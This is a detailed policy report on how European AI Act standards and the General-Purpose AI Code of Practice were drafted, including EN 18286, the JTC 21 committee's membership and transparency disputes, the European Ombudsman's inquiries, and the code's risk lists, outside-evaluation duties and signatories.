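The European Commission chose to use its own AI Office staff and scientists for these assessments instead of outside consultants. The assessors work from a checklist that CEN and CENELEC helped write. It requires a standard to agree with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. The standard's rules must also cover the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. That last requirement makes sense for a machine but is awkward for a standard on how a company manages itself.

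About a dozen officials had already tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow EU law. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it and may write its own "common specifications" instead.

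The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. Providers that follow the standard are now presumed to meet Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026) by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. If an inspector visits the recruitment company, it can show that it followed EN 18286 instead of having to show from the law's general wording that its procedures are good enough. An inspector who disagreed would have to explain what was still wrong.

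The recruitment company couldn't use EN 18286 to show that its training data met the law, even if its data collection procedures were excellent, because the presumption doesn't cover the Act's separate rules on data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which is somewhat overstated because the standard mainly covers a single article of the law.

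A member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it thinks a cited standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then reviews its own decision to cite the standard and decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies, trade unions and citizens have no right to object under this procedure, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

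### More than three years for one standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| October 2024 | The quality-management project wins approval |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes without a finished standard |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues an amended request |
| October 2025 | The public enquiry on the quality-management draft opens |
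| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish EN 18286; a law postponing the high-risk duties takes effect |
| August 2026 | The amended deadline passes with most of the standards unfinished |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |

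The August 2026 deadline comes from slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament's research service gives August 2025, but that seems to be a mistake, because the September 2025 slides show the deadline as upcoming.

EN 18286 took about 41 months from request to citation. The enquiry and formal vote took only 20 weeks of that, so shorter voting periods would not have saved much time. The project waited 17 months for approval, and the EU didn't publish the final AI Act until 14 months into that wait. Drafting took another year. In its slides, the JTC 21 secretariat blames the delays on the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. This is the committee's own explanation, but it fits the dates.

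Most high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but legislators postponed them, partly because private committees had not finished the standards. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), lists late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Anyone who wanted the duties to start later could benefit from slow drafting, although the slides and the dates don't show that anyone slowed it on purpose.

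The legislators have tried to avoid a repeat. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready. That puts more pressure on JTC 21, but if it is late again, companies will have to meet the deadlines without the standards. As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard for the AI Act that CEN and CENELEC have published or the Commission has cited. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity, datasets and bias were still in development at the last official count, in October. The recruitment company therefore has a year to prepare for several duties without knowing what the standards for them will require.

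### How ISO and NIST do it

National bodies also approve ISO standards, but each body, including the American and Chinese ones, has one vote regardless of population. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by countries taking part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The standard adopted in the first row of the voting table would have failed under these rules, since only 58 per cent of the countries supported it. No country is obliged to adopt an ISO standard, so ISO/IEC 42001 can be widely used around the world without giving a company any presumption of conformity in Europe.

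The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, wrote its AI Risk Management Framework without holding a vote. It ran workshops, published drafts and invited comments, and its staff then decided on the final text. NIST published the framework in January 2023, about 18 months after first asking for public comments. It moved this fast partly because voluntary guidance is easier to agree on than requirements an inspector can check. Following the framework creates no general presumption that a company complies with federal law.

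NIST's method makes clear who is responsible for the text, and Congress can question the agency about it. It also makes the text easier for a government to change. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A European government that wanted a similar change to EN 18286 would have to persuade enough other countries' standards bodies, or object formally and hope the Commission agreed.

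## Who writes the European AI standards, and who can check them

EN 18286 is harder for one government to rewrite than NIST's framework, but outsiders can't easily find out who shaped it. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standard, and the two bodies don't publish its minutes or its experts' employers. Critics suspect that large technology companies dominate the committee, but this is hard to prove or disprove without those records.

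Who sits on JTC 21 matters more than for most technical committees. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU has long used harmonised standards for product safety, but had never used them to show that a product respects fundamental rights. A machinery committee can test how much force breaks a safety guard, but JTC 21 may have to decide how much effort a recruitment company should make to keep its software from rejecting applicants unfairly. Engineers have no special authority on that question. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called such decisions "broader discretionary choices".

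### Why companies sit on the committee

The European Commission defended industry's role in its February 2026 reply to Anjinho, arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical one takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. A committee without engineers might, for example, try to protect job applicants by requiring a recruitment company to test its software on every possible combination of their characteristics, a test nobody could finish.

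The Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own policy expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that this rule would force companies that provide AI systems to leave JTC 21, which would then lose their expertise.

This is a good argument against excluding companies but a poor one against disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes to be public. An engineer from an AI company could accept all of that and keep her seat. The group also asked for rules similar to those for expert groups, so the Commission had some reason to discuss exclusion, but it could have adopted the disclosure rules without the ban.

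### Two counts of one committee

In its own count, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants. Companies and consultancies accounted for 55 per cent of them (about 79 people) and civil society for 9 per cent (about 13).

The European Commission responded by citing an internal survey. In a questionnaire launched on 14 March 2025, a task group on inclusiveness within JTC 21 had asked experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

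| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Participants whom the group identified | Experts' answers |
| Number of people | 143 | Not given in the Commission's reply |
| Main result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" |
| Civil society alone | 9% | Not given in the Commission's reply |
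| Consultants | Counted with companies | Unclear; some may be "independents" |

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A self-employed consultant would be counted as industry in the first survey but might well have called herself independent in the second. If eight of the 143 people described themselves that way, the industry side would shrink from 79 to 71 and the rest would have a majority of one. Small Business Standards is also hard to classify, because it represents companies but EU law treats it as one of the groups whose participation needs support.

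The Commission's total also combines people with very different interests. An official might want strict rules or might want to help a national company, and a professor might depend on industry for research money. Since the Commission didn't break the total down, civil society's share could be about 9 per cent in its survey too. In January 2025 the Commission had described the number of civil society experts as exceptionally high for a standards committee, but even if that is true, 9 per cent may still be too little.

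Outsiders can't check either count against an official list. The Commission says it holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The questionnaire's results are on the same platform, which requires a personal login.

A complete list of the experts' employers would help, but it wouldn't show who had the most influence. An expert who writes the first draft of a clause can have more influence than ten who attend the meeting and say nothing. National delegations have the votes, so a multinational company that can take part through subsidiaries in several countries may influence several delegations, even if it sends few people to JTC 21. To measure influence, a researcher would need to know who proposed each change, who opposed it and what the committee did with it.

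### What it costs to take part

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be overlooked. The figures below are their average yearly grants for all standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
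| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Seems mostly to monitor the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Suppose an expert costs €800 a day and spends one day a week on a single standard. Over the 41 months that EN 18286 took from request to citation, she would cost about €142,000, or 11 per cent of ETUC's grants for the same period. Following seven standards that closely would take about 80 per cent of the grants, leaving little for work on machinery standards or anything else that affects workers. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay for all seven.

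In a June 2025 evaluation, the Commission found that EU money covered most of the four organisations' costs. The organisations still had trouble with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are run, and a lack of awareness and skills. They also thought that patchy participation at national level reduced their influence in Europe. National bodies have the votes, so ETUC could persuade a working group to add a clause protecting job applicants and then lose it because few trade unionists had spoken to those bodies.

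Several other groups are active, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. The Commission funds the four organisations and also wants the standards finished quickly, so they may hesitate to delay a draft. There is no evidence that this has happened, and without the grants some of them might not take part.

### Whether participation changed a text

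Most of the evidence about public-interest groups is about their participation, such as which working groups they attend and which posts they hold. Small Business Standards' leadership of an important working group is evidence against the claim that the largest companies control everything. It doesn't show that the organization made the standards better for consumers, since small firms may also dislike expensive requirements.

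The AI Act already required much of EN 18286's emphasis on fundamental rights, so that emphasis isn't clear evidence of a consumer group's influence. The clearest known case of someone steering the work is the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. ANEC or ETUC may also have won important changes, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Anyone who kept the public-enquiry draft of EN 18286 could compare it with the final standard and see what had changed. To learn why, they would also need the comments and the committee's answers. CEN and CENELEC's rules make this difficult. An expert can generally reuse her own contributions if this doesn't harm the use of the joint text, but when she uses information that isn't in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids her to name other participants or their employers unless they agree. The minutes themselves are confidential. ANEC could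 probably publish a clause it had proposed, but it would struggle to say publicly which company had opposed it.

These rules apply even to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process. It tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details. It had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Commission.

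The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, criticises the content of the standards. It says JTC 21's work focuses on procedures and documentation, and thinks the committee avoids some questions or answers them inadequately. Standards that set no limit on unfair rejections, such as EN 18286, suit companies because companies can then make the hardest decision themselves.

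That doesn't prove capture, because Article 17 itself mainly requires procedures, and a committee of engineers, trade unionists and officials might be unable to agree on a number. The institute suggests having the Commission write common specifications on safety and fundamental rights, and creating a separate body to develop AI benchmarks. Either would move some of the decisions away from JTC 21. In February 2026 the Commission wasn't planning to write common specifications, although it said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards.

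### Six drafts and a smaller group

The delays led to a more direct conflict over participation in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC chose a small group to draft six delayed standards and experts on the committee, JTC 21, protested. A few months later, the Commission wrote that it had urged the two organisations to deal with the problems in the committee.

There is a reasonable case for a smaller group, since it can agree on wording faster and companies need time to prepare before the legal duties begin. But it is much easier to change a clause during drafting than after a group has settled on a compromise. ETUC or ANEC might have followed a draft for two years and then had no seat when the drafters made the important choices. They could still comment at the public enquiry, but by then they would be asking the committee to reopen finished work.

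The smaller group has had little visible success so far. By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC appeared to have published only EN 18286 for the AI Act. Its public enquiry was already about to begin when they changed the procedure. The other drafts might have been even later without the change.

### What the courts have opened

The argument for more openness depends heavily on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The first arose from an Irish case in which James Elliott Construction sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The stone was supposed to meet a national standard based on a harmonised European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard, even though a private organisation had written it.

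In October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard is part of EU law. Its reasons included the Commission's role in requesting and supervising standards and the legal effect of citing them. If the recruitment company and a regulator disagreed about what a clause of EN 18286 means, an Irish court could presumably ask the Court of Justice. The Court also described the Commission's supervision of the standards bodies as "detailed monitoring", which makes it harder for the Commission to treat their work as a private matter.

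Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies own the copyright and earn money by selling copies. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits. It held that the public interest in reading rules that form part of EU law outweighs the commercial harm of disclosing them.

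The judgment concerned finished standards, and the European Commission argues that it applies only to them. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling gives the public no right to see drafts. Minutes and experts' proposals never become law. The Commission concludes that it must refuse to release such material because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

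| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Working drafts and minutes | Organisations taking part, and some Commission officials |
| List of JTC 21 members | People with access to the committee's platform |
| Members' employers | Not listed on the platform |
| Draft at the public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body |
| Cited standard | Anyone, on request to the Commission |

The first part of the Commission's argument seems right, because the court based its decision on the legal effect of the standards. But people may want to see the minutes for a different reason, to learn whose interests shaped a rule, even though the minutes bind nobody. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

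The commercial argument is also stronger for drafts than for lists of experts' employers. If CEN and CENELEC had to release a nearly final draft, some customers might not buy the standard, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales. In January 2025 the Commission had also cited the protection of personal data, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone.

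### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) traces the case to a complaint from a civil society organisation. The organisation, Corporate Europe Observatory, had first tried to get answers from the Commission.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Commission answers the group's questions and meets its representatives |
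| 12 May 2025 | The group requests experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of one working group |
| 16 July 2025 | The group complains to the Ombudsman |
| 28 August 2025 | The Commission replies that it doesn't hold the documents |
| 26 September 2025 | Anjinho opens an inquiry and sends the Commission 13 questions |
| 12 February 2026 | The Commission answers |
| 30 April 2026 | Anjinho requests a meeting about the Commission's legal powers |
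| 27 November 2026 | Anjinho asks the Commission to make the process more transparent |

In August 2025, the Commission told the group that the department responsible for AI didn't receive agendas or minutes directly. Yet five officials in that department's AI compliance unit and a few others in the Commission can log in to JTC 21's folders on the committee's platform. EU law gives people a right to request documents that an institution holds. If the Commission doesn't consider itself to hold documents that its officials can only open on someone else's platform, they can supervise the committee without creating records that the public can request. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider, but it didn't.

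The inquiry got the Commission to accept more responsibility. In January 2025, the Commission denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Thirteen months later, it acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, although it still left the technical content to CEN and CENELEC. It listed improvements it had made since the James Elliott judgment, such as citing standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It also listed its handbook on standardisation, although that dates from the year before the judgment.

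In November, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing the standards act more openly. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private, and she can't order the Commission to follow her advice. By the five-question test, she can demand an explanation from the Commission, ask for more and judge its conduct, but she can't impose a consequence. She can embarrass the Commission or take the matter to the European Parliament.

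The outcome also came too late for the first standard, EN 18286, which went through its public enquiry and final vote while Anjinho was still investigating. The Commission cited the standard six weeks before she finished. More openness could still help people follow the drafting of the standards on risk management, data and bias, if the Commission acts before the committee finishes them.

### What the Commission could require

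The Commission's draft Standardisation Regulation, published on 6 October, would increase transparency and cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* adds that standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities participate effectively. Public registers would give free access to standards developed under EU law.

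The registers would mostly write the Public.Resource.Org judgment into legislation. A job applicant could use them to read the rules that the recruitment company follows, but not to find out who wrote those rules. Some of the measures to speed up standard-setting could reduce participation. The proposal would, under certain conditions, allow wider use of specifications written by groups outside the official European bodies, and those groups might not let unions or consumer organisations take part. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the final text.

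The Commission may not need to wait for them. It told Anjinho that the standards bodies' procedures were internal matters, but its 2025 request for the AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and public-interest groups take part. The next request could require them to publish those reports and include the number of experts from each kind of organisation, counting consultants separately. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but the Commission might then write the specifications itself.

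## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI as a test of open drafting

For general-purpose models, the Commission has already tried another way of writing rules, in which its AI Office ran the process and independent experts wrote the text. The resulting General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025 and stands in for standards that the Commission hasn't yet requested. It matters more to frontier developers than EN 18286 does, because it covers how they test and secure the models themselves.

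### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code. According to the European Commission, the eligible applicants formed a plenary with four working groups, and the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair them. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing the gravest risks, reducing them through technical safeguards, and governing them inside companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs decided on the wording.

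*European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, developers, civil society groups and officials from member states. A closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, lists more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses to three drafts. That is about 530 responses per draft, so for each draft, a large share of the participants probably submitted no written response.

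In each round the chairs released a draft, discussed it with the working groups, collected comments and rewrote it. Participants could speak at the meetings or send written comments afterwards, typically within two weeks. They had no vote and the chairs didn't need consensus, so no participant, whether a trade union or Google, could block a clause by objecting to it.

This made the process fast but put a lot of pressure on the chairs. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had mostly clarified and added detail because they had had little time since receiving comments on the first draft. The final text was due in May 2025 and came out about two months late.

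Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. These workshops later became the main reason for complaint.

### The list of risks

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks" but defines these only in general terms, so the code had to name the risks that every such provider must assess. The drafters shortened this list twice.

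| Text | Comments due | Risks every provider had to assess |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 28 November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; automated AI research |
| Second draft | 15 January 2025 | The same, without automated AI research |
| Third draft | 30 March 2025 | The same four as in the final text |
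| Final text | | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

The final code still treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and a provider has to consider it when assessing the dangers on the list.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made a more contentious change by moving discrimination to a second list of risks that providers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were making part of the law optional. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process, complaining that the code neglected the public's right to reliable information.

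There is a respectable legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model can sort job applicants unfairly as easily as a strong one, so discrimination doesn't obviously qualify. But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and a model used by thousands of employers could spread one bias very widely. The final code partly addresses the critics' concerns by requiring providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each provider makes the first judgement about whether any exist.

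Companies had been pushing for a weaker text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation. The next draft took discrimination off the main list. The timing is consistent with company influence, but Meta's general complaint doesn't show that company pressure caused this change. Showing that would require a company's request to remove discrimination and some record of why the chairs agreed. The chairs might have made the same change based on the Act's definition alone.

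### Outside evaluation

The first draft called for sufficient independent testing of a model before release, possibly by the AI Office. Every later draft kept outside scrutiny, but the duty changed in two ways.

The third draft required independent risk assessments, including model evaluations, but the final text requires only independent model evaluations. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. A full risk assessment would also cover whether the company's safeguards are good enough and whether its decision to release the model makes sense. Under the final text, the company makes that broader judgement itself. It must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a report before release, but no independent assessor has to review that reasoning first.

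The duty also has two main exceptions. Under one, a provider can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. If a developer releases a minor update to an assessed model, and its own tests show no new skill in biology, hiring evaluators to repeat the work would cost money and reveal little. But the provider runs that comparison itself, so it could test carelessly and then skip the outside check that would have caught the mistake.

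The other exception applies when a provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This is realistic because there are so few, and the provider has to start looking early. But the provider decides whether an applicant is good enough. After release, the code requires providers to give some independent evaluators free access to the model for further testing, which may catch problems that the earlier tests missed.

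CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had called the third draft's external assessments burdensome. The final wording gave the industry part of what it wanted, which again is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. The chairs also refused to drop a duty that some of the largest companies disliked and would probably have removed if they had controlled the drafting.

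Of the two provisions, the one on outside evaluation is better evidence that the experts were independent. When Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with evaluators in 2026, they had already accepted some outside testing of their most capable models by signing the code the year before. But wider access for evaluators, such as METR's at Anthropic, goes beyond what the code requires.

### The complaint about privileged access

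Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Euronews (2025) reports that the groups relied on interviews and lobbying papers. Their main evidence was that the providers had separate workshops. They said that other participants in the general meetings could do little more than vote with emojis for the questions they wanted answered.

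Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Access at that stage can matter more than a comment on an early draft, because other participants have no further round in which to respond.

The Commission had defended the workshops from the start by saying that providers would have to follow the code and that the AI Office would share minutes with everyone in the plenary. This defense has some merit, since only a developer can say whether a proposed test takes two days or two months. The minutes also gave outsiders more than they get from JTC 21. But outsiders who read what Google told the chairs were not there to challenge it. The AI Office could have invited two or three independent engineers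 to each workshop to do that. The chairs don't appear to have answered the complaint publicly.

Everyone in the plenary could submit written comments, so civil society had a say. Participation was unusually wide, though access to the chairs was unequal. One security executive quoted in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confused the two when asking why only a handful of large companies had given input.

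The two groups filed a separate complaint with the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they also claimed that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter. Such conflicts would matter more if the consultants summarised hundreds of comments for the chairs than if they only booked rooms, because the summaries could affect which comments the chairs noticed.

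Companies lobbied over the code, and so did the American government, whose mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to it. That letter would have carried weight in any drafting process, because the Commission had other business with Washington and the chairs were working to the Commission's timetable.

### What a signature does

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the AI Act's duties either way. Those that sign can show that they meet these duties by following the code. Those that don't must show it some other way, which could take more time and effort, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

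Suppose two developers have each built a model that the Act covers, but only one has signed the code. The signatory follows the code's procedure for assessing cyberattacks and sends the AI Office the required report. The other developer has to design its own procedure and explain why it is adequate. Its method may be just as good, but the AI Office has no agreed text to compare it with, so the office will probably ask more questions.

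A signatory doesn't get the legal protection that EN 18286 provides. The European Parliament's research service notes that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, although the Commission describes the code as a comparable tool for compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could accept that a developer had followed every measure and still find that it had broken the law. This seems unlikely in an ordinary case, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have both confirmed that the code is adequate.

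The Commission could give the code "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, a formal decision on how a law applies. Without one, the code is voluntary, and a company that finds a measure too expensive can leave and defend its own method of complying with the Act. Leaving is less attractive than abandoning the White House accord because the company's duties under the Act remain.

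### Who signed

The day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI and Google signed within weeks, though Google complained that parts of the code could slow development or expose trade secrets. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

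The list of signatories in European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stood as follows in September 2026.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, among others |

Most of the leading American developers had therefore signed at least the chapter on catastrophic risks. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so it has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories. They signed up mainly to rules on documentation and copyright.

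xAI declined those rules, complaining that the copyright provisions overreached, but it still has to satisfy the Act on both subjects by other means. It could sign only part of the code because the chapters are separate. This probably brought in a frontier developer that would otherwise have stayed out, but it also let xAI choose the duties it preferred. If every company did the same, the code would be less useful for comparing them.

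Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence of how safe its models are. Meta may have had a better method of its own, or it may have wanted to avoid describing its method in a form that officials could easily check. The Act lets the Commission find out by asking Meta for information.

Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to make sure they all apply the code in the same way. This matters because phrases like "similarly safe" will mean whatever companies and officials come to accept. Civil society groups took part in writing that wording but can't be signatories, so they seem to have no seat where the companies discuss how to apply it.

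### Since August 2026

In late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent information requests about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies and hadn't named the companies. Receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

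Only 22 companies had signed all or part of the code, so at least nine of those that received a request hadn't signed. Evidently, the Commission can question developers that don't sign. By the five-question test, this improves on a voluntary report because the Commission chose the subject and the companies must answer. Citizens can't yet judge the result because they don't know which companies were asked or how those companies answered.

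A signatory that had kept its records in the form the code requires could presumably answer quickly. That would be the clearest practical use of the code so far, but there is no public account of how the Commission has used the code in judging the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or a finding against any provider by the time of the Arab 48 report, though ten weeks is too short to infer much from that.

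The rules also don't apply to every model yet. A provider that put a model on the European market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply. An open licence doesn't exempt a model that poses a systemic risk, which matters for Chinese developers, many of which release their models under open licences.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has argued that the Act can keep up with systems that escape control because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The code partly supports her argument, since it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August 2026, more than three weeks before it emailed anyone in Australia. But the rule may not have applied, because the model was unreleased and the victim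 was outside Europe, and a report to the AI Office wouldn't necessarily have reached the victim.

### The missing energy data

The AI Act requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. If the figure is unknown, they can base an estimate on the computing resources they used. But the code lets a provider that lacks essential information from its chip or cloud supplier state what is missing instead of giving an estimate. A dispute about electricity exposed this weakness, which has little to do with lobbying.

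Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

His argument looks strong for an ordinary training run. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip draws up to 700 watts. The developer can multiply 7 megawatts by 2,400 hours to get 16,800 megawatt-hours, even without the cloud company's electricity bill. Cooling and other equipment might add 20 to 50 per cent. The result would be rough, but the Act requires only an estimate. The exemption makes more sense if the supplier won't reveal which chips it used or how long they ran.

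Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to amend the code. The Commission replied that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the energy clause and explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the code.

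If the Commission's position is correct, nobody is clearly responsible for a faulty clause. The experts wrote it, but they had finished their work. The Commission approved it, but says it could only accept or reject the whole text. The companies follow it and can point to the approval. Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would have made the Commission more clearly accountable for its contents.

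Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). This doesn't change the code, but her inquiry made the Commission answer questions about a clause it had approved. For now, a developer can still leave the energy consumption figure blank if it explains what it doesn't know.

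### Compared with a standards committee

The code and EN 18286 cover different subjects, so a comparison can't isolate the effect of the drafting method. Still, the differences are large.

| | Code of practice | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on the wording | 13 experts chosen by the AI Office | National delegations, then a vote of national bodies |
| Drafts open to the public | Three | One, at the public enquiry |
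| Time taken | 11 months from the call for participants to the final text | 41 months from request to citation |
| Legal effect | A way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| Who can correct a fault | Disputed | The committee can revise the text, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation |

The code does much better on openness. Anyone could see that discrimination was on the main list in one draft and gone in the next, and could complain before the text was final. ANEC's members can't easily show the public a comparable change in a JTC 21 working draft. The code's published drafts were an obvious model when Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make standards bodies more open. But the drafts don't show who asked for each change, and the campaigners needed interviews and a confidential paper to learn even part of what the companies had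 said.

The code was also much faster than EN 18286, even excluding the 17 months that the standard spent waiting for approval as a project. Part of the reason is that the experts could settle disagreements themselves. They also left many questions open, such as who counts as a qualified evaluator, which moves some of the delay into enforcement. The speed also put smaller groups at a disadvantage. A large company can have lawyers read a long draft in two weeks, while a charity with one policy officer may have to choose a single chapter. The public enquiry on EN 18286 gave groups 12 weeks.

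Balance is harder to judge. Nobody had a vote on the code, so a company with subsidiaries in ten countries couldn't win over ten delegations, as it might in JTC 21. But it needed to persuade only a few chairs, and it could try to do so in private workshops. Much depends on whom the AI Office appoints. The 13 experts it appointed in 2024 kept a duty that the industry disliked, but a future AI Office under political pressure could choose people who wouldn't, and no national body could vote the text down.

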